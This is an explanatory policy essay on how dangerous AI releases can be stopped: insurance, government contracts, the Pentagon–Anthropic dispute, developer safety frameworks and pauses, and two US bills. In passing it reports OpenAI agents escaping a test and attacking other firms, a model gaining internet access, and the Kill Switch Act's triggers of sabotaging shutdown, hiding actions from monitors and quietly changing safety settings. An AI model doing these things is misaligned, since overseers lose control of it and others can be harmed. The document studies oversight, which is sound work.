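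Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable suggests that a compulsory policy would need a limit, with the public bearing any losses above it.

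When insurers withdraw, a developer has more of its own money at risk, which might make it more careful. But then nobody outside the company has a financial reason to examine the model before launch. A few new firms are trying to change that. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Its customers are mostly businesses that build agents, and its coverage is far too small for the disasters that worry governments most.

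### Governments as customers

A government can refuse to buy a model without passing a law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write these into their contracts. A company that broke the terms could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Developers are free to sell everyone else a different version, but maintaining two versions is extra work, so a big customer's terms can influence what the public gets.

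California is trying to use its own purchases to promote safety and privacy. On 30 March 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. The order's purpose was to "explore stronger AI standards", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), although some news reports said it required suppliers to prevent misuse of their technology. If the state adopts the certifications, a developer without one could still release its model to everyone else in California.

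Government purchasing can also push developers to be less cautious. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the company wanted to keep restrictions that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. He threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act or else declare it a supply-chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both essential to national defence and a danger to it.

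Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal notice in early March was narrower. Anthropic read it as restricting only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

Anthropic could have absorbed the loss of the contract, since its revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much bigger threat, because customers with military business might drop Claude as a precaution. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

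Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the president's instruction and one designation. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she did not think arguing over contract terms made a company likely to do so. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict. After these interim rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, while other agencies were free to use it.

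### When refusing to buy becomes coercion

The Pentagon had a good case for buying from another supplier. It wanted a product without certain restrictions, Anthropic wouldn't sell one, and no supplier has a right to a contract. But Hegseth went further in his announcement and tried to control what other companies bought for their own purposes. A contractor using Claude to write marketing material posed no obvious danger to a weapons system.

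The Supreme Court has drawn a similar line. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may not punish a group's speech by pressuring private companies to cut ties with it. Neither case concerned AI, and judges usually defer to the military on security. But together they provide a workable test of whether the government is choosing what it will use or making other people's business with a supplier depend on the supplier's obedience.

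By that test, a department that buys only models with an outside audit is acting as an ordinary, if demanding, customer. If it also told every bank and hospital with a federal contract to drop any developer that launched a model without an audit, it would be using its purchasing power in place of a licensing law. That pressure would be hard to call soft, because a developer might have to accept the condition to stay in business.

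## Developers' own release thresholds and pauses

A developer can hold back a model without pressure from a regulator, a court or a customer. Most frontier developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The first frameworks were voluntary, but some laws now require large developers to publish one.

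The promises in these frameworks are usually conditional: if a model shows a certain capability, the company will not release it until a certain safeguard is in place. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, it will launch the model only with filters that reliably block such requests. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and the promise requires little of the company until then. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguard, and it can usually rewrite the policy.

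Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold for help with weapons, so it launched the model with stronger filters and tighter security. It had prepared these safeguards in advance, as developers are supposed to do under an if-then promise.

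### From threshold to decision at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep filters on what users can get from the model, exempt only trusted users, reward people who report jailbreaks, and guard the weights against theft.

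The policy sets no fixed test for this threshold. Anthropic dropped the tests it had specified in advance in October 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too often. Its staff now run whatever evaluations they think appropriate, sometimes with outside help, and present their findings in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.

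The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, only after they decide. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same danger anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review, but the reviewers can't block a launch. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so many people would know if executives ignored a bad result.

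The most consequential threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model passes this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more chips normally give developers the equivalent of 9 times as much computing power each year, doubling the speed would give them 81 times as much (9 × 9). Anthropic calls models past this threshold "highly capable", and its remaining promises to delay apply mainly to them.

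### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first policy went further, committing the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. But the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold and posed a serious risk to the world, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

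In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general commitment. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay developing and releasing highly capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival is careless about safety. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

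The company's reason is that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

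Critics answer that the promise was valuable only because it might one day require a sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic itself concedes that the situation it fears, in which a cautious developer stops and reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before it was tested, so no one knows whether rivals would have followed its example.

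OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also make allowance for competitors. The table compares them with Anthropic's policy.

| | Will it hold back a release? | Will it halt development? | What if rivals are less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in the two situations described above | Yes, in the same two situations | The promises to delay mostly fall away |
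| OpenAI | Yes, if a model with "High" capability lacks adequate safeguards | Yes, at "Critical" capability, until it has set suitable safeguards | It may relax its safeguards, but must say so and stay stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, until an internal body accepts the safety case | No firm promise, though some internal use needs a safety case | It treats some safeguards as advice for the whole industry |

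As written, OpenAI's promise to halt development is now the strongest of the three. In May 2026, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and published a separate document to show regulators how it complied with the law (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 promise may be changed or dropped.

### Why a lone pause is unstable

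Suppose Larch, the invented company, and Alder, an invented rival, have each finished a model with weak safeguards. Each can launch now or spend a year improving them. The market is worth $10 billion over that year. If both launch, or both wait and sell their older models, they split it equally. If only one launches, it takes $8 billion and leaves the other $2 billion. Every launch also costs each company an expected $2.5 billion, because it risks a disaster that would bring lawsuits, lost customers and a crackdown on the whole industry.

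| | Alder waits | Alder launches |
|---|---|---|
| Larch waits | Larch $5bn, Alder $5bn | Larch −$0.5bn, Alder $5.5bn |
| Larch launches | Larch $5.5bn, Alder −$0.5bn | Larch $0, Alder $0 |

Larch is half a billion dollars better off launching than waiting, whatever Alder does. The same is true for Alder, so both launch and end up with nothing, although both would have made $5 billion by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Larch pauses alone, it loses money and the public still faces Alder's model.

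A shared rule changes the result if breaking it costs a developer more than the $500 million gained. A $600 million fine would be enough if the authorities caught every violation. If they caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is 500 times too small even if every violation is caught.

The companies might also enforce the deal without a fine. Larch could promise to wait for as long as Alder waits, and to launch as soon as Alder does. If Alder broke the deal and Larch followed a month later, Alder would earn one month of revenue at $5.5 billion a year, about $460 million, and nothing after that, instead of $5 billion. This threat works because nobody can launch a popular product in secret. A company could much more easily cheat on a promise to delay training or to keep its safeguards strong.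 The deal would break down if a third developer refused to join and took customers from both.

Developers can have reasons besides profit to keep going. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads, and only 60% if someone else does, stopping alone makes the world less safe. The logic is sound, but staff at OpenAI can do the same calculation with the names reversed, and the two companies can't both be right. A slowdown by everyone would be better than either outcome if it raised the chance of success above 80%.

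The payoffs depend on how much of the harm the company expects to suffer itself. If each launch cost Larch an expected $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, Larch would do better to wait even if Alder went ahead. This may help explain why two developers paused in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was overhauling its controls after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and its models were reaching the "critical" level for hacking. The 2025 framework commits the company to halting development at that level. *eWeek* also reported that the extra monitoring would add 20% to the computing cost of development.

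OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its emergency procedures had not worked as planned. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the run didn't shut down automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand only after two and a half hours, according to Luo (2026) in the Beijing News article *Behind OpenAI's Call to Hit the Brakes*.

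On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, because OpenAI's statement did not define the bar.

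OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is much faster than the September shutdown, but much of that delay came from people deciding what to do, and the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to decide. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

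### What Anthropic paused in November

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November he announced several steps by his own company. These steps affect different stages of a model's life, though some news reports treated them as a single six-week pause.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

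Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the pause has no fixed length and will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic found that these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Customers can still use models already on sale. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

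Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves.

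*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of what these steps would achieve. Using its model, the group estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

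These estimates count only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks could still be useful if Anthropic's security staff use them to make the weights much harder to steal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, a commitment that will probably outlast the delay.

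Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier, and they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A short pause may therefore hurt a leading company less than the payoff table assumes. But one morning's share price is weak evidence about a pause long enough for a competitor to take the lead. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

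Anthropic based these decisions on its executives' judgement, not on any of its published thresholds. That makes them faster and more flexible than an if-then rule, but also easier to reverse. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which nobody outside the company could check.

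### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

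In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Such a request matters most just before a launch, because a critical report published a month later can no longer affect the decision to launch.

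People with this access could probably resolve the doubt about Anthropic's training delay, because they could see what the company's chips were doing. They could also tell whether a developer had quietly weakened a safeguard, which would undermine a deal between rivals. But METR has less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them. METR also depends on the company for continued access, which gives it a reason to be selective about challenging the company.

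### Promises that bind several developers

The widest promise dates from May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The pledge contains no exception for reckless competitors, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no one can penalise a company that ignores them.

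Developers became more interested in acting together during 2026. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should determine the rules, while Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

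On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under this if-then commitment, all developers would face the same limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time.

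It would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it is a single number that laboratories can compare if they use the same text and units.

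Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's own figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity might be useful alongside other measures, but a limit based on it alone would have the same weakness as a compute threshold.

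Such an agreement could also raise antitrust problems, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Governments could reduce that risk by taking part, but the main international attempt so far is weak. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An effective limit would need at least Google and Meta, since either could take customers from any developer that waited.

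## Bills that would let the US government stop a model

Congress has never passed a law written to stop dangerous AI models, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls in June 2026. That year, members of Congress proposed bills that would explicitly give officials the power to stop a model, with limits on that power. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined rules for frontier models with measures on workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as drafted. The group wanted the bill to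 override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, that day. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by early December.

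### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a hard stop, meaning a release goes ahead unless the Secretary acts.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary can issue the order at once but must explain the urgency in writing and then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

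Every order must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them, and any repair that would remove the danger. An order can cover only some users or uses. For instance, the Secretary could let hospitals keep using a model while cutting off anonymous accounts.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing within the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The order expires seven days after the decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary has already replaced it with a final order. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

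A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. Section 8 doesn't require the department to publish methods for measuring the risk, but if it has published any, it must apply them before making the finding.

Apart from constitutional claims, no judge can review a provisional order unless a final order follows, so a model could stay offline for 45 days without any judge looking at the evidence. Once a final order is issued, a federal court in Washington can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the government.

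A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI took in about $36 million a day in 2025, so the maximum fine for one violation would have been less than a third of that day's revenue. Wilful disobedience would also be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, which would probably deter executives who might treat the fine as a business expense.

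The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other federal action taken wholly or substantially on that ground. Officials could still act for other reasons, such as keeping a model from foreign spies, so the government could try to justify a safety order on one of those grounds instead.

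### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act, like California's SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons SB 53 covers. Help with a weapon counts only if that help isn't publicly available.

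An imminent catastrophic risk is then "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, even if the disaster is not close. A model on sale that could help a terrorist start a pandemic would qualify even if no terrorist had tried to use it that way. On that reading, the Secretary could act early, perhaps before launch. But a judge might decide that Congress used "imminent" for a reason and ask for evidence that a disaster was near. Congress would need to settle this before passing the bill, because the two readings would give the Secretary very different powers.

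The bill would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would have continuing access to the company's records and would judge whether its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. If a model failed that test and posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have to consider an emergency order but wouldn't have to issue one.

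The section may cover less over time. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it, even as better algorithms make smaller models dangerous.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act is about the danger a model poses, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mostly about how a model has behaved. The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of four things:

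- a model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model hid an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor or stop it
- a model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or cost at least $100 million
- its developer or operator lost control of it, which includes any case where it pursued a goal they did not intend

Two of these could happen often. An AI agent that quietly changes a safety setting to finish its work may meet the definition of loss of control without harming anyone. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so such a change wouldn't justify taking the model away from every user, but it would justify some kind of order.

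The government could not use the bill against a model that is dangerous because it does exactly what its user wants. If a model would help anyone design a deadly virus, officials would have to wait until somebody had died, and even then the developer might blame the user.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so it might not cover the cyberattack that drew attention to it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents. The agents had escaped from a test. The government could argue that the test ended when they reached other companies' computers, but the bill's text is unclear on this.

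Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. The duty would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. It would not cover a company that only publishes model weights for download.

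An order under the Kill Switch Act has no end date, so a model stays off unless officials act to bring it back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would come back if officials did nothing further. A company subject to a Kill Switch Act order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary must answer within five days. If the Secretary doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also go straight to a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order. The maximum fine for disobeying is $20 million a day, just over half of OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025.

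### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Dario Amodei published an essay on 10 June, two days before the government's order took his company's newest models offline. The essay called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

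Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then review the developer's risk report and publish its opinion. For the power to block a model, Anthropic offered options instead of a single design. In one of them, an agency could act only if

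- the developer had not published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale. Anthropic also suggested that the agency might have to ask a court for these remedies. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

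Another suggested safeguard would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to invent a danger, but would also stop them from acting on a real one the evaluator had missed, even if government scientists had found it. The design therefore depends heavily on good evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges developers might shop around for lenient ones, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

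OpenAI's June proposal would create only a waiting period, because CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a developer could also launch if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff. The institute treats legal liability for severe harm as the backstop. That might work against a rich company, since a lawyer could show a jury that it had ignored a federal warning, but liability is weakest for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

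Third Way, a centre-left think tank, has also proposed government vetting with a time limit. The limit protects developers from indefinite delay. The vetting's value to the public depends on whether officials can stop a model they find dangerous.

Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model from Larch, the invented company, can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. OpenAI's proposal would let Larch launch the model anyway. Anthropic's would let the agency act if Larch's evaluator agrees about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the launch, at least if "imminent" is read literally. The Kill Switch Act would not let officials act yet.

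| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, concealment, sabotage of a shutdown, or serious unintended harm | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | A planned release |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | An agency, perhaps with a court | CAISI tests, but the developer decides |
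| If officials do nothing | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
| Length of a stop | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | Until the developer fixes the problem | None after the deadline |
| Review | Department hearing, then a court after a final order | Request to the Secretary, or an appeals court | Fast court review | No order to review |
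| Penalty | $10 million per violation per day, and prison | $20 million a day | Fines that rise with global revenue | Liability for severe harm |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered in part, if the company also sells such systems | Developer must report on its riskier internal models | Test applies before release |

### June 2026 under section 8

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter about Fable and Mythos on 12 June. If the FRONTIER Act had been law then, to issue a provisional order he would have needed to conclude that keeping the models online created a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. If the bypass did make a cyber weapon usable, as the administration claimed, that would fit the definition.

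Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. The bill's wording makes this harder to argue. It excludes information already available in a similar form, but only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A published report of a software flaw would therefore help Anthropic, but showing that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit might not. Anthropic could still argue that help anyone can get from Haiku is "publicly available" and so never counted towards the risk.

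Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice and, according to the company, no useful details, which would hardly have been a real chance to fix the problem. Lutnick could have skipped the notice by explaining in writing why he couldn't wait, and he might well have done so. But his order would still have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, so Anthropic's engineers would have known what to repair.

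He also wouldn't have needed a rule about foreigners, because Section 8 applies directly to Americans' use of a model. He could have ordered Anthropic to block hacking requests or limit Fable to customers it had checked, without making the company work out who was a citizen.

The deadlines would have been as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect |
| 15 June | Congress must have the order and its preliminary basis |
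| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| 27 July | The order lapses at the latest, unless a final order replaces it |

If Anthropic had requested a hearing on 13 June, the department would have had until 13 July to decide, and the order would have lapsed by 20 July. If Lutnick had instead issued a final order on 13 July, it would have run until 11 October unless he lifted or renewed it.

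The department lifted its controls on 30 June, before a hearing decision would have been due and before the order would have lapsed. The FRONTIER Act would have required the government to give reasons, but the hearing would not have brought Fable back any sooner. Anthropic's fastest route would have been to apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer such an application within 14 days, so one filed on 13 June would have needed an answer by 27 June, though the Secretary could have refused it.

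Customers would have had less legal recourse. Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June, could not have challenged a provisional order on the grounds it raised under export law. Only the developer can ask for a hearing, and no court could have reviewed the provisional order until a final order replaced it. Because the government restored access before that point, no judge would have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

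Lutnick might also have tried to send the same export letter despite section 8. He had given as his reason the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, a different ground from catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have sued and cited officials' public statements about a cyber weapon as evidence of the real reason. A judge would then have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

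The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because the complaint was that people could misuse Fable, not that Fable had acted against its developer's wishes. The bill is more likely to have covered OpenAI's escape in July, unless its exclusion for testing applies. Section 8, which extends to development and internal use, could also have covered the escape. The attack did far less than $1 billion of damage, but the Secretary could have argued that the next escape might do much more.

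### Could officials use the power against companies they dislike?

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the June dispute as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". It noted that on 5 June, a week before the order, a national security directive had required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. An administration willing to do that might also use an emergency power to punish one of those companies.

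Section 8 gives some protection by requiring officials to write down their reasons, show them to Congress within three days and defend them at a hearing. But the Secretary makes the decision alone and can overrule the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who is supposed to supply the expertise. The Secretary also chooses who runs the hearing. And the public might never learn the reasons, because the bill requires the department to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

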